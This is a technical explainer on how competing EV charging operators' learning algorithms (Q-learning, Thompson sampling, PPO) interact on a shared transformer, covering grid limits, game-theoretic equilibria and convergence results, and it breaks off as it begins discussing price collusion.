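# Multi-agent learning among competing charging-point operators and its effects on the electricity grid

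## Charging operators, the local grid and learning software

A charging-point operator is a company that runs chargers for electric vehicles and sets prices, charging times or both. Many operators now leave part of this work to software. Operators in the same town compete for the same drivers, and the cars they charge draw power through the same cables. If their programs learn from experience, each has to adapt to conditions that the others keep changing, which computer scientists call multi-agent learning. The programs may settle on high prices without anyone having agreed to them, and they may schedule so many cars to charge at the same hour that the local network cannot carry the load.

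Researchers have mostly studied the two worries separately. Economists who simulate competing price-setting programs tend to leave out the grid, while engineers who simulate load peaks tend to include the grid but leave out rival operators that learn. So it matters which literature a given result comes from.

By the end of 2025 the world had more than 7 million public charging points and more than 43 million private ones, according to *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency's yearly survey. Drivers charge privately, at home or at work, almost 75% of the time, and use public fast chargers only 10% of the time. Operators compete on price at public chargers, but most of the charging that software could move to another hour happens at private ones.

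### Who sets the price and who moves the load

Electricity suppliers buy power on the wholesale market and sell it to households and businesses, including charging operators. In *EV charging pricing, explained* (2025), a series by ChargeUp Europe, a trade association of operators, Maxwell Philp of the payment company Plugsurfing describes how the price drivers pay is built up. The operator sets a base price that has to cover energy, grid fees for its connection, installation, rent and maintenance. A mobility service provider, whose app or card works across many networks, then adds its own costs. Some operators buy energy on the spot market, but many prefer long-term contracts that shield them from price spikes. An operator with such a contract has little reason to lower its prices when wholesale power is cheap, because its own energy costs don't fall.

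An aggregator is a company that schedules the charging of many vehicles on their owners' behalf. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's electricity system operator, explains that grid operators pay for flexible demand only above a minimum capacity, which one car cannot reach. An aggregator can meet this minimum by combining many cars. It sells their combined flexibility and sends each charger either a changing price or a direct instruction.

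The distribution system operator (DSO) runs the local cables and transformers and has to keep them within their limits, but it normally doesn't set the price at the charger or decide when a car charges. It can reinforce the network, which is slow and expensive, or vary how much capacity some customers may use from hour to hour, which engineers call active network management. When Sygensys wrote, British network companies typically used active network management to restrain small generators and were only planning to extend it to vehicle charging. Many of them also had few measurements of the low-voltage network, and Sygensys quotes the equipment maker Lucy Electric calling it a "data blind-spot".

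One firm can have several of these roles. Tesla makes cars and runs chargers. Sygensys expects some manufacturers and leasing companies to include charging in a lease and then sell the flexibility of their fleets.

An operator sets the price that drivers pay and, within limits, when and how fast each car charges. At a motorway site, the driver wants to leave in twenty minutes, so the operator relies mostly on price. At a depot or a block of flats, the cars stand for hours, and the software can charge them one after another to keep the site below the rating of its supply. Fast chargers have some flexibility too. Tesla's new site in California can adjust its power consumption to what the local grid can supply, according to deCourville (2026) in *This New Tesla Supercharger Station Can 'Talk' To The Power Grid*.

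The price decision moves load as well, and by a good deal. *The Impact of Dynamic Prices on Electric Vehicle Public Charging Demand* describes a field experiment in the United Kingdom with about 110,000 customers, on a platform that covered 60% of the country's public charging infrastructure. The experimenters cut prices at about a fifth of the chargers during hours of cheap electricity, and assigned customers at random to different price levels. A 15% cut raised charging across the platform by 30%, and a 40% cut raised it by 117%. About half of the increase came from drivers switching between charging apps, so the extra load on the network was presumably much smaller than the headline figure. Still, an operator that changes its prices also changes what its chargers draw, whether or not it has the grid in mind. (The experiment belongs to the price side: it measured demand, with no rival programs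 learning and no transformer in view.)

### How a local network is sized

The low-voltage network is the last stretch of the grid. A transformer in a small substation lowers the voltage to the level that homes use. Several cables called feeders run from the transformer, each serving a row of customers. The transformer's rating is the load it can carry continuously without overheating. Engineers give it in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which are nearly the same as kilowatts for ordinary car chargers.

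DSOs do not build this network to supply everything its customers could switch on at once. A house may draw 10 kW for a few minutes while the oven and kettle are both on, but a hundred houses do not do so in the same minute, so planners commonly allow only one or two kilowatts per home at the shared peak. The usual British home charger, however, draws 7 kW for hours, as much as several houses at their allowed peak, even though a typical car uses only about 2,500 kWh a year, compared with 3,800 kWh for a typical home, according to Sygensys.

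The spread of individual peaks over time is called diversity. The coincidence factor measures diversity as the peak of the combined load divided by the sum of the individual peaks.

When ten 11 kW chargers each run at full power at some point in the evening, their individual peaks add up to 110 kW. If the drivers come home at different times and at most four cars charge at once, the combined peak is 44 kW and the coincidence factor is 44 ÷ 110 = 0.4. If all ten cars instead wait for the same cheap hour and start together, the combined peak is 110 kW and the factor is 1, although the cars take the same amount of energy.

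Whether this does any damage depends on what else is running. Suppose the transformer is rated at 250 kVA and the houses draw 200 kW at six in the evening. Four cars bring the total to 244 kW, just inside the rating, and ten bring it to 310 kW, which is 24% above it. At midnight, when the houses draw only 80 kW, the same ten cars bring the total to 190 kW, well within the rating. Moving charging into the night therefore makes sense while cars are few. With thirty cars charging, however, the midnight total would be 410 kW, well above the evening total with ten.

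Diversity is still high at fast-charging sites. In its busiest hour of the month, a typical European site draws about a fifth of the power its connection allows, according to *What are the most expensive 15 minutes of a charger's year?*, an analysis by the charging-data firm Chargalytics. This suggests that the chargers seldom all run at once when drivers arrive as they please. The figure is not quite a coincidence factor, because the divisor is the size of the connection, and a figure for a whole hour can hide shorter peaks.

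Too much simultaneous charging can do three different kinds of harm, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

**Overheating** depends on how much current the equipment carries and for how long. The heat produced in a cable or a transformer winding grows with the square of the current, so a load 24% above the rating produces about 54% more heat in the windings. An oil-filled transformer takes hours to warm up and can withstand a short overload. Repeated overloads shorten its life because heat ages the insulation. By a common engineering rule, the insulation ages twice as fast for every six degrees Celsius above its design temperature.

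**Voltage outside limits** appears at once and depends on where the chargers are along the feeder. Voltage drops along a cable as current flows through it, so customers at the far end get the lowest voltage. The European standard allows roughly 10%, or 23 volts, either side of 230 volts. An 11 kW charger draws 16 amperes on each of its three phases. If the ten chargers are at the end of a feeder with a resistance of 0.1 ohm per phase (some hundreds of metres of ordinary cable), four charging at once lower the voltage there by about 6 volts and all ten by 16, not counting household load on the same cable. This can happen without overloading the transformer. The voltage can also go too high. Sygensys points to a 2014 study by Kundu and Hiskens, who found that a brief dip could make many chargers trip together, and that the sudden loss of load could then push the feeder voltage above its limit.

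**Disturbed system frequency** affects the whole interconnected grid. The frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, stays steady only while generation matches consumption from second to second. The national system operator, not the DSO, manages it. The disturbance depends on how much load changes across the country and how suddenly. Chargers on thousands of feeders could upset the frequency by switching on or off in the same second, even if no feeder were near its limit. A single transformer could overheat every night without visibly affecting the frequency.

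Sygensys says the start of a cheap tariff period, whether intended or accidental, could switch too many chargers at the same moment. It also warns that control may become unstable when several smart devices in one building each optimise only their own operation. These are informed concerns more than findings, since they come from brainstorming sessions with industry experts and some of the scenarios are deliberately extreme. Sygensys also develops products for managing demand. Both warnings concern the grid, and neither involves competing operators that learn.

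### What reinforcement learning is

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns to make good decisions by trial and error, without being given the right answers. For example, an agent might set prices for an operator with a single site. At the start of each hour it receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which might include the time, the number of occupied chargers, the cost of electricity and the price at the site across the road. It then picks an *action*, which here is a price for the coming hour. At the end of the hour it receives a *reward*, a number such as the profit the site has made. A rule called the *policy* determines which action the agent takes in each state, and the agent learns by changing the policy to increase its total reward over time.

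One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Say the estimate for setting a price of 60 cents at a half-full site is €40 over the rest of the day. The agent sets that price, and the next hour's profit plus the current estimate for the hours after it comes to €50. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the new figure, to €41. After thousands of such steps, the estimates settle if the environment does not change. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can supply the estimates.

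The agent also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying prices other than the one with the best estimate so far. Otherwise it will never learn what another price, such as 45 cents, would have earned. The programmer can, for instance, have it pick a random price one time in twenty. With real customers, these experiments lose the operator money and goodwill, which is one reason to train agents in a simulator first.

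An agent of the same kind can control charging times. The state then includes which cars are plugged in and when they must leave, and the action is the power each car receives. In either case, what the agent learns depends on the reward its designer chose. If the reward is the operator's profit, the temperature of the local transformer affects the policy only if an overload reduces that profit, through a fee or a cap on the operator's power. When several operators share a network, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too.

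Much automated pricing does not need software that learns by trying out actions and collecting rewards. A rule such as "charge the high rate when four fifths of the stalls are full" involves no learning. A program that estimates from past sales how demand responds to price, and then calculates the most profitable price, learns from data but need not learn in this way. All three approaches could look the same to a driver looking at an app.

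### Automated pricing in use

Software that changes prices is already common at American fast chargers. Bloomberg News' *Surge pricing and midnight discounts* (2025) reported in May that nearly 40% of the country's roughly 10,700 public fast-charging stations had recently begun to adjust their rates often, in response to factors such as weather, events, holiday traffic and the cost of electricity. EVgo, which has about 1,100 stations, said that algorithms were constantly adjusting prices throughout its network. Its chief executive, Badar Khan, said, "We're looking to maximize margin." At one EVgo station in Rancho Cordova, California, 70 kWh cost about $35 (50 cents per kWh) between midnight and 6 a.m. and about $48 (69 cents per kWh) between 1 p.m. and 9 p.m. EVgo credited the scheme with filling more of its chargers overnight.

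Tesla's sites probably account for most of the 40%. Bloomberg News also mentions "a similar pricing program" at Tesla's 2,500 or so stations, which together with EVgo's make 3,600, or about a third of the national total. But most of Tesla's sites were not following live demand in May 2025. Tesla had introduced separate on-peak and off-peak rates in 2020, according to the news site Teslarati, and only in May 2025 did it begin testing prices based on how busy a site was, at ten sites, according to Juurikas (2025), in *Tesla pilots Supercharging pricing based on how busy the Supercharging station is*. A count for 2024 by the data firm Paren, reported by the trade publication EV Engineering & Infrastructure, differs considerably from Bloomberg's. It found fixed prices 80% of the time, prices by time of day 16%, and charges by the minute or hour about 4%. The gap may partly reflect real change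 between the two dates, and it probably also reflects differences in what each count treats as dynamic.

In November 2025 Tesla extended live pricing from the original ten locations to 550 more, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Changed Supercharger Pricing at 550 Locations* (2025). Notebookcheck's *Tesla rolls out live Supercharger pricing to avoid peak rates* places them in California, Florida, Illinois, New Jersey and New York. That is the most recent public count, a little over a fifth of the Tesla sites in Bloomberg's figure. The price depends on how many stalls are occupied. Drivers see it before plugging in, and it stays the same for the whole session. It can therefore influence whether and where someone charges, but a later price change doesn't affect the load from cars already plugged in. Tesla says that the average price has not changed, and that higher prices at busy stations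 sent drivers to other stations. This means shorter queues for drivers, but it also means that some load moved from one grid connection to another. Whether that helped the grid depends on which of the two connections had spare capacity.

Other networks use simpler schemes. In June 2026 Electrify America was telling customers about prices by time of day at some stations, which appeared to be new for that network, according to the Dashboard Symbols blog post *Electrify America now offering time-of-use pricing* (2026). The market has grown since the 2025 figures. Paren counted 80,964 fast-charging ports at 14,614 locations in the United States by the end of September 2026, as reported in Lewis's *Tesla still leads US fast-charger growth* (2026). Most networks held their prices steady, while Tesla's prices for non-members rose by 15% in a year. That rise does not by itself show that an algorithm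 set the prices, since a company can also raise them manually.

Very little is public about how this software works. Tesla's *Understanding Live Pricing at Our Charging Sites* explains that prices follow real-time occupancy but doesn't give the formula. The company has called the scheme a "live feedback loop", which could equally describe a learning agent or a simple threshold rule. EVgo mentions algorithms but doesn't name a method. Driivz, a vendor whose software serves 150,000 chargers worldwide, claims that its pricing models can increase operators' revenue by up to 20%. None of these accounts mentions reinforcement learning, so they give no basis for assuming that the deployed systems use it.

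By May 2025, the consultancy Stable Auto was setting rates at about 5,000 US chargers, many of them belonging to Blink Charging and EV Connect. Operators that look like competitors to a driver may therefore get their prices from the same software supplier.

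## How independent agents learn on a shared transformer

Several operators can run chargers on the same transformer, each with its own learning program. Computer scientists model this as a Markov game, in which agents act repeatedly and their combined actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. The charging game is also partially observed, because no operator can see the whole network.

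### The game

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines such a game by its players, states, actions, observations and rewards, and the probabilities that connect them. In a charging version, the players are the operators, and each time step might last fifteen minutes. The state *s* contains everything that affects what happens next: the cars at every site, their battery charge and departure times, the household load, the transformer temperature and the wholesale power price.

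Operator *i* observes only a small part of the state. It has data on its own cars and energy contract, and it can look up the prices its rivals post. It normally has no reading from the transformer and cannot tell how much power its rivals' chargers draw. It then chooses an action *aᵢ*, which is a price, a charging power for each car, or both. All operators act at the same time, and the next state depends on the current state, all the actions and chance. Each operator then gets a reward *rᵢ*(*s*, *a₁*, *a₂*, …), which for a company would be its sales minus its energy costs and any payments for overloads. Because the reward depends on everyone's actions, an operator's profit can fall even when its own actions stay the same.

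The shared capacity limit ties the operators together. If the transformer is rated at *C* and the houses draw *h* at a given moment, the chargers can safely draw

*p₁* + *p₂* + … ≤ *C* − *h*

where *pᵢ* is the total power of operator *i*'s chargers. No operator controls the left-hand side alone, and usually none of them can observe the right-hand side. Models differ in what happens when the sum is too large. The transformer may simply run hot, the DSO may charge a fee, or a control system may cut off some of the cars.

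Two engineering models show what an agent can observe. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), each charging station receives the power and voltage at neighbouring points of the network, its own solar output, the prices for buying and selling electricity, and the time and energy that each of its cars still needs. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives six stations coarser information, such as battery levels in four bands and distances in three. This makes 1,152 possible states, few enough to list in a table, and each station only accepts or rejects the next car. Both models reward all stations for a common result, so the stations cooperate, whereas competing companies would each seek their own profit.

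In a Nash equilibrium of the game, no operator can gain by changing only its own policy. In practice, researchers look for an approximate equilibrium, in which no operator could gain more than a small amount this way. They also have to specify what information the agents can learn from. An independent learner uses only its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) specify that such a learner has no access to the other agents' policies, losses or estimates, or to a shared source of random numbers, which is roughly the position of rival companies.

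### Two operators and two hours

Suppose operators A and B must each deliver 200 kWh to parked cars in either of two one-hour slots. The energy costs each operator €20 in the cheap hour and €28 in the expensive one. The transformer has 300 kW to spare in each hour, which is enough for one operator drawing 200 kW but 100 kW too little for both.

If nobody pays for the overload, both operators choose the cheap hour because it saves each of them €8 whatever the other does. The transformer is therefore overloaded every day.

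Each operator imposes part of the overload's cost on others, since neither would cause the overload alone and neither bears all of its cost. If the overload costs €12 in lost transformer life and moving one operator to the expensive hour costs only €8, the two operators and the DSO would together be better off if one moved. But if the DSO splits the €12 equally between the operators, each pays €26 for the cheap hour, which is still less than the €28 for the expensive hour, so neither moves. An operator that moved would save itself €6 and its rival €6, but it has no reason to count its rival's saving.

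A larger charge changes the choice. The table shows what each operator pays if the DSO charges both of them €16 whenever they use the same hour.

| | B in the cheap hour | B in the expensive hour |
|---|---|---|
| A in the cheap hour | A €36, B €36 | A €20, B €28 |
| A in the expensive hour | A €28, B €20 | A €44, B €44 |

There are now two equilibria in which the operators use different hours, one with A in the cheap hour and one with B there. Both avoid the overload, but each operator prefers the one in which it gets the cheap hour.

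In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, both operators choose their hour at random. If B takes the cheap hour with probability *q*, A expects to pay 20 + 16*q* in the cheap hour and 28 + 16(1 − *q*) in the expensive one. The two are equal at *q* = 0.75. When both operators choose the cheap hour with this probability, they both charge in the cheap hour on 56.25% of days and both in the expensive hour on 6.25%, so they overload the transformer on 62.5% of days. Each pays €32 on average, which is more than the €28 that the operator in the expensive hour pays when they split.

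Raising the charge does not eliminate the overlap. With a charge of *F* euros, each operator in the mixed equilibrium chooses the cheap hour with probability 1/2 + 4/*F*, and the two choose the same hour on a share of days equal to 1/2 + 32/*F*². This share falls as *F* grows, but never below one half. A charge below €8 only increases the operators' bills, because the cheap hour remains the better choice even for an operator that expects the other to choose it too.

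*Decentralized Charging of Plug-In Electric Vehicles with Distribution Feeder Overload Control* (2013) already turned an overload into a price. In its scheme, the utility sends each vehicle a price function that reflects the overload on its feeder, and each vehicle then minimises its own cost.

Independent agents can fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose both operators start in the cheap hour, and each day both choose the hour that would have been best against the other's choice the day before. Both move to the expensive hour. The next day, both move back because the cheap hour was empty the day before. They keep switching together forever and overload the transformer every day. If they took turns, the first move would put them in different hours and end the overload.

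They can also break the pattern without talking to each other. If each operator that wants to switch does so only with probability one half, then on any day when they are together there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them moves, after which neither wants to move again. They separate in two days on average, and the chance that they are still together after five days is about 3%.

*Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, accepted in 2011) describes an early example of the same oscillation, in a model with many vehicles where the price of power rises with total demand. Before the night begins, every vehicle proposes its cheapest schedule, the utility adds up the schedules and announces the total, and the vehicles propose again. Intervals with high demand in one round tended to have low demand in the next, and the process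 did not settle. Adding a large enough penalty for deviating from the average schedule of all vehicles made the proposals converge within a few rounds and fill the overnight dip in demand. The study models the grid of a whole region and does not include competing companies or learning from experience.

### Q-learning, Thompson sampling and PPO

The operators in the example could calculate their best choice because they had the cost table. A learning agent doesn't have the table, so it has to learn what its choices cost by making them and paying the result.

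Q-learning can do this with one estimate per action if the agent ignores the state. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, write the update as

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + *α*(*r* − *Q*(*a*))

where *r* is the latest result of action *a* and *α* is the learning rate. Give both operators starting estimates of €20 and €28, a learning rate of 0.25 and no exploration. On the first day both pay €36 in the cheap hour, and the estimate for it rises from 20 to 24. After two more days it stands at 29.25. This is above 28, so on day four both try the expensive hour, meet there and pay €44, which raises that estimate to 32. They go back to the cheap hour for two days, try the expensive one again, and so on.

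After the thirteenth day, the estimate for the expensive hour is 37.25. The estimate for the cheap hour rises towards 36 but never exceeds it, so neither operator tries the expensive hour again and the overload recurs every day. Either operator could cut its bill from €36 to €28 by moving alone, but each has tried the expensive hour only on days when the other did too.

Exploration lets the operators escape this situation. If one operator picks the expensive hour at random while the other stays, it pays €28. Its estimate of the cost of that hour falls to about €35, below its estimate for the cheap hour, so it keeps choosing the expensive hour. With two operators, even very simple learners can therefore learn to use different hours, as long as they keep exploring.

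Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems, explores by drawing each estimate at random from the range that the evidence still allows, rather than by making an occasional random choice. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026), in *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, use Thompson sampling to pick charging times. In their simplest version, the agent counts how often charging worked in each time slot and how often congestion prevented it. At the start of the day, it draws a probability of success for each slot from a distribution that narrows as the counts grow. It multiplies this probability by the gain from charging at the forecast price and picks as many of the best slots as the car needs. If congestion stops the car, the agent chooses again among the remaining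 slots. In the evening, it adds the day's results to its counts.

A more capable version, linear Thompson sampling, replaces the counts with a linear formula that predicts a slot's reward from the forecast price, the time of day and the week of the year. The formula lets the agent apply what it has learned about cheap, sunny slots to slots it has seldom tried. Each day the agent draws the formula's coefficients at random, within a range that shrinks as data accumulate.

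Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps no list of slot values from which to choose. A neural network, the policy, takes in the car's situation and gives the probability of charging now. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. Training goes in rounds:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a while and records what happens.
2. It compares the results of each decision with the critic's prediction. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if things went better than predicted.
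3. It changes the policy to make decisions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it corrects the critic.
4. It throws the records away and starts again with the new policy.

PPO's distinctive feature is that its third step limits the incentive to change the policy. Rate and colleagues set this limit at 0.3, so the agent gains nothing in training from changing a decision's probability by more than 30% in one round. If charging at noon had a probability of 0.40 and turned out well, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.52. The limit keeps one lucky day from drastically changing the policy, but it also slows learning.

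### An environment that learns back

If all other operators kept their policies fixed, each operator would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Its expected reward for an action would be an average over the others' possible actions, weighted by their probability under those policies. In the example, when B takes the cheap hour half of the time, A expects to pay €28 in the cheap hour and €36 in the expensive one. Once B has learned to take the cheap hour every day, A pays €36 in the cheap hour and €28 in the expensive one. The expensive hour is now the better choice for A, although the tariff, the transformer and A's own policy have not changed.

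As each agent learns, it changes the environment for the others, a problem called non-stationarity. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), this invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms, which assume that the same action in the same state keeps leading to the same results on average. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that two situations that look identical to an agent may turn out differently because the others have changed their strategies in between. The problem gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies, and competing operators probably know very little because they keep their software secret.

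Algorithms cope with the problem by forgetting old observations, some much faster than others. Carissimo and colleagues explain that a Q-learner with learning rate *α* needs about 1/*α* observations to catch up with a change. A smaller *α* averages out more noise but is slower to follow moving targets. A congestion game has both, so no value suits it perfectly.

Plain Thompson sampling gives old observations as much weight as new ones. Suppose a slot is free on 900 of the first 1,000 days, and then the neighbours' cars block it every day. After 100 blocked days, the estimated chance of success is still 82%. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the same estimate from 90% to below 10% in three weeks. PPO discards its records after each round, so old behaviour doesn't affect it in the same way.

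Thompson sampling can do worse against an informed opponent. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) presents a small game with one unknown payoff and an opponent that never makes the move that would reveal it. The Thompson sampler stays uncertain and makes a losing choice in a quarter of all rounds, however long the game runs. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas two operators can both gain by avoiding each other. The counterexample also doesn't rule out that Thompson samplers do well when they play each other.

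### What is known about convergence

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general Markov game is believed to be intractable, even when the agents act only once. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern of joint behaviour from which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a policy of its own. If a coin toss decided each morning which operator gets the cheap hour, each would pay €24 on average, and an operator that always took the cheap hour instead would pay €28. The coin toss is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it requires both operators to see the result, and independent learners have no such shared signal.

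Even this weaker goal is hard to reach. Under a common assumption of complexity theory, Yorulmaz and colleagues proved that no algorithm can bring independent learners close to it in polynomial time in every discounted game. They also gave what appears to be the first method for independent learners that needs less than exponential time without restricting the game, but its guarantee is weak. For days with *H* decisions each and no discounting, the error after *T* days shrinks like *T* to the power −3/(3*H* + 1). With 24 hourly decisions, halving the guaranteed error takes about 21 million times as many days. Discounting the future improves the guarantee. These are worst-case results, and an actual charging market could be much easier.

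Charging has some structure that can help operators settle on a stable outcome. We can assign each outcome of the example a number: 56 if both operators take the cheap hour, 72 if both take the expensive one, and 48 if they split. Whenever one operator moves alone, its own cost changes by exactly as much as this number. For instance, leaving the crowded cheap hour saves it €8, and the number drops from 56 to 48. Such a function is called a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. Every move that reduces an operator's own cost also lowers the potential, so operators that make such moves one at a time must eventually stop, at a Nash equilibrium. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) notes that in congestion games, where the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it, moves made in turn reach an equilibrium, while simultaneous moves can cycle without settling.

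Independent learners can also exploit the potential, and Etesami (2026) reviews the now substantial theory on how fast they do so in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*. Most of the earlier guarantees require exact information about the effect of each policy, or agents that hold their policies fixed while they collect data. For agents that learn continuously from their own payoffs, there was a proof that they eventually reach equilibrium, but no bound on the time. Etesami proves a bound that holds even when the potential fits the game only approximately, as it might for operators of unequal size. The average gap to equilibrium over *T* steps shrinks like *T* to the power −2/15, so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps, and some error remains if the fit is poor. The agents also have to observe the full state, which charging operators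 can't.

Jordan and Kamgarpour give a proof for independent learners under partial observation, which they believe is the first of its kind. Each agent remembers a short window of its recent observations and actions. After a batch of days, it works out the best reply to what it has experienced, but shifts its policy only part of the way towards that reply. Like the coin in the two-operator example, the partial step keeps simultaneous corrections from overshooting.

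The proof requires that the game have a potential, that old information lose its value quickly, and that all agents agree beforehand to run the same algorithm. Each agent's state must also develop independently of what the others do, so that only the rewards link them. Charging can satisfy this last condition if overloads only result in a fee. The condition fails if an overload cuts cars off, because the charge in one operator's batteries then depends on the others' decisions. It also fails if drivers choose between operators by price.

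Agents also need to explore to succeed, but they can explore too much. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied a smooth form of Q-learning in which agents choose better actions more often but never exclusively. They proved that it converges in potential games, even when the agents differ. The outcome depends on the exploration rate, and a tiny change in the rate can make equilibria appear or vanish. They also constructed games in which exploration raises everyone's payoff by an arbitrarily large amount, and others in which it lowers everyone's payoff by an arbitrarily large amount. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) likewise found a single fixed point at high exploration rates and varied behaviour below a critical rate.

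The two operators show such a threshold at an exploration rate of roughly €7.50, where the rate is the cost advantage that makes an operator about 2.7 times as likely to choose one hour as the other. At a rate of €8, there is only one equilibrium, in which both operators choose the cheap hour about 62% of the time and overload the transformer on 53% of days. Below the threshold, they can settle into mostly different hours, and at €4 they choose the same hour on only 13% of days.

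Ordinary Q-learning with constant exploration may not settle. Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 Q-learners that repeatedly chose among three routes through a road network over 100,000 rounds. Everyone does best, with a travel time of 1.5, when the drivers divide evenly between two of the routes. The third route is a shortcut that always looks at least as fast to each driver, and in the Nash equilibrium every driver takes it and the travel time is 2. The learners repeatedly jumped from this equilibrium towards the even division, then drifted back to the shortcut over many rounds. These cycles were short with a learning rate of 0.7 and long with a rate of 0.01.

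The cycles come from out-of-date estimates. An agent updates only its estimate for the route it has just used, so its estimates for the other routes reflect earlier traffic. When Carissimo and colleagues let the agents update their estimates for all three routes at the same rate, the cycles disappeared. This suggests that publishing the transformer's load in every time slot, including those an operator did not use, might make learning more stable among charging operators. This is an inference from a road-traffic simulation that includes neither charging prices nor a transformer.

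On these roads the cycles shortened the average journey because the equilibrium was inefficient. The two operators' split equilibria, by contrast, are already the cheapest outcomes, and any departure from them costs money and overloads the transformer.

Choosing a learning rate is itself a game between the algorithms' designers, because the best rate for one agent depends on the rates of the others. Carissimo and colleagues found that when all the other agents had a learning rate of 0.6, which was about the best for the group, a single agent did best with a rate near 0.01. When the others learned slowly, a single agent did better by learning fast. They found no common setting that everyone would want to keep. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning speed matters for learned prices too, since firms can profit from slow learners. Operators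 are therefore unlikely to arrive on their own at the same algorithm with the same settings, although most convergence proofs assume that they do.

### Twenty vehicles and one transformer

Rate and colleagues tested different learners on a shared transformer in simulation. Their study is about the grid rather than competition between operators. The agents are vehicles that try to charge cheaply, and no company sets a price. The cost of power varies with solar output but not with how much the vehicles charge.

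Twenty vehicles arrive around nine in the morning and stay for seven to ten hours. They charge at 22 kW and need their 92 kWh batteries to be 80% full when they leave. On average each needs about 37 kWh, or less than two hours of charging. The transformer can serve between 20% and 100% of the fleet at once, depending on the experiment. At 30%, or six vehicles, charging the whole fleet takes at least five and a half hours with the transformer fully used, so the vehicles have to spread their charging over most of the day. The power prices come from four years of Belgian solar data. Rate and colleagues generated 4,000 days from them, trained the agents on 3,000 and tested them on the other 1,000, and ran each experiment five times.

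The baseline was greedy scheduling, in which each vehicle picks the cheapest quarter-hours of its stay and tries again if congestion stops it. No method can beat this when price information is perfect and there is no congestion. When capacity was scarce, however, greedy scheduling had the lowest average reward and the most cars leaving without enough charge. All vehicles have the same price list, so they all pick the same quarter-hours.

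The ranking of the learners depended on how tight the capacity was. When the transformer could serve 70% of the vehicles or more, linear Thompson sampling did very well and became reasonably good within a few days. PPO was still improving after 3,000 days. When the transformer could serve only 20% to 30% of the vehicles, PPO and two related methods earned slightly more than linear Thompson sampling, and up to about 50% they left fewer cars short of charge. Replacing the true prices with day-ahead forecasts lowered the results of Thompson sampling but not those of the other three methods.

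The most informative experiment put ten vehicles learning with PPO and ten learning with linear Thompson sampling on the same transformer. At 70% capacity, the Thompson samplers again learned faster and did better. At 30%, they quickly reached a good result, but their reward on the test days then fell as training continued. Rate and colleagues explain that the Thompson samplers concentrated on certain time slots, while the PPO vehicles gradually learned a better compromise between price and congestion around them. Thompson sampling assumes an environment that stays the same on average, but the PPO vehicles kept changing it.

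PPO needed about 500 days to overtake Thompson sampling. An operator could hardly let its customers wait that long, so it would have to train the agents in a simulator and hope that the simulated neighbours resemble the real ones. Thompson sampling could keep up with a rival better if it forgot old data, but as Rate and colleagues point out, it needs at least a year of memory to learn how prices and solar output vary with the seasons, and that is too long for tracking a rival.

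In the formal model, if more vehicles choose a slot than the transformer can serve, none of them charge. The simulator disconnects only the excess vehicles, chosen at random. If seven vehicles try to charge when there is room for six, the formal rule stops all seven, while the simulator stops one. Joining a crowded slot is therefore much less risky in the simulator, and the rewards measured there may not apply to the formal model. The transformer is never overloaded under either rule. The study measures congestion as missed charging, not as heat or low voltage.

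The agents here are also individual vehicles, whereas an operator may control many. An operator with ten cars behind the transformer can schedule them around each other and only has to guess what other operators' cars will do, which should make congestion easier to avoid. But an operator can also set prices and draw customers away from its rivals, which none of these vehicles can do.

Research on companies that learn at the same time as their customers is at an earlier stage. *Learning-Based Policy Design for Resource Planning and Pricing* (Aminikalibar, 2026), a doctoral project presented in May, proposes that competing charging providers first learn prices, then capacity and finally locations, while drivers with different and private preferences learn where to charge. The project addresses the price side of the subject, and the congestion it considers is on roads and in queues. Because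 the agents may never settle exactly, Aminikalibar proposes to measure how much any one of them could still gain by changing its policy alone. In the two-operator example, that gain is €8 a day when both use the cheap hour under the €16 charge, and zero once they use different hours.

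## Price competition and tacit collusion between operators

Rival operators affect each other through their prices as well as through the transformer they share. A site that cuts its price takes drivers from a nearby rival, and when software sets both prices, each program learns from profits that depend on the other's price. Economists know this pricing game well, but the charging models based on it limit only the number of chargers, not the capacity of the cable that supplies them.

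### When the cheaper site is full

In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model of price competition, two firms sell the same product, every customer buys from the cheaper one, and either firm could serve the whole market. The more expensive firm sells nothing, so the two undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Francis Edgeworth later studied the case where neither firm can serve the whole market, which economists call Bertrand-Edgeworth competition.

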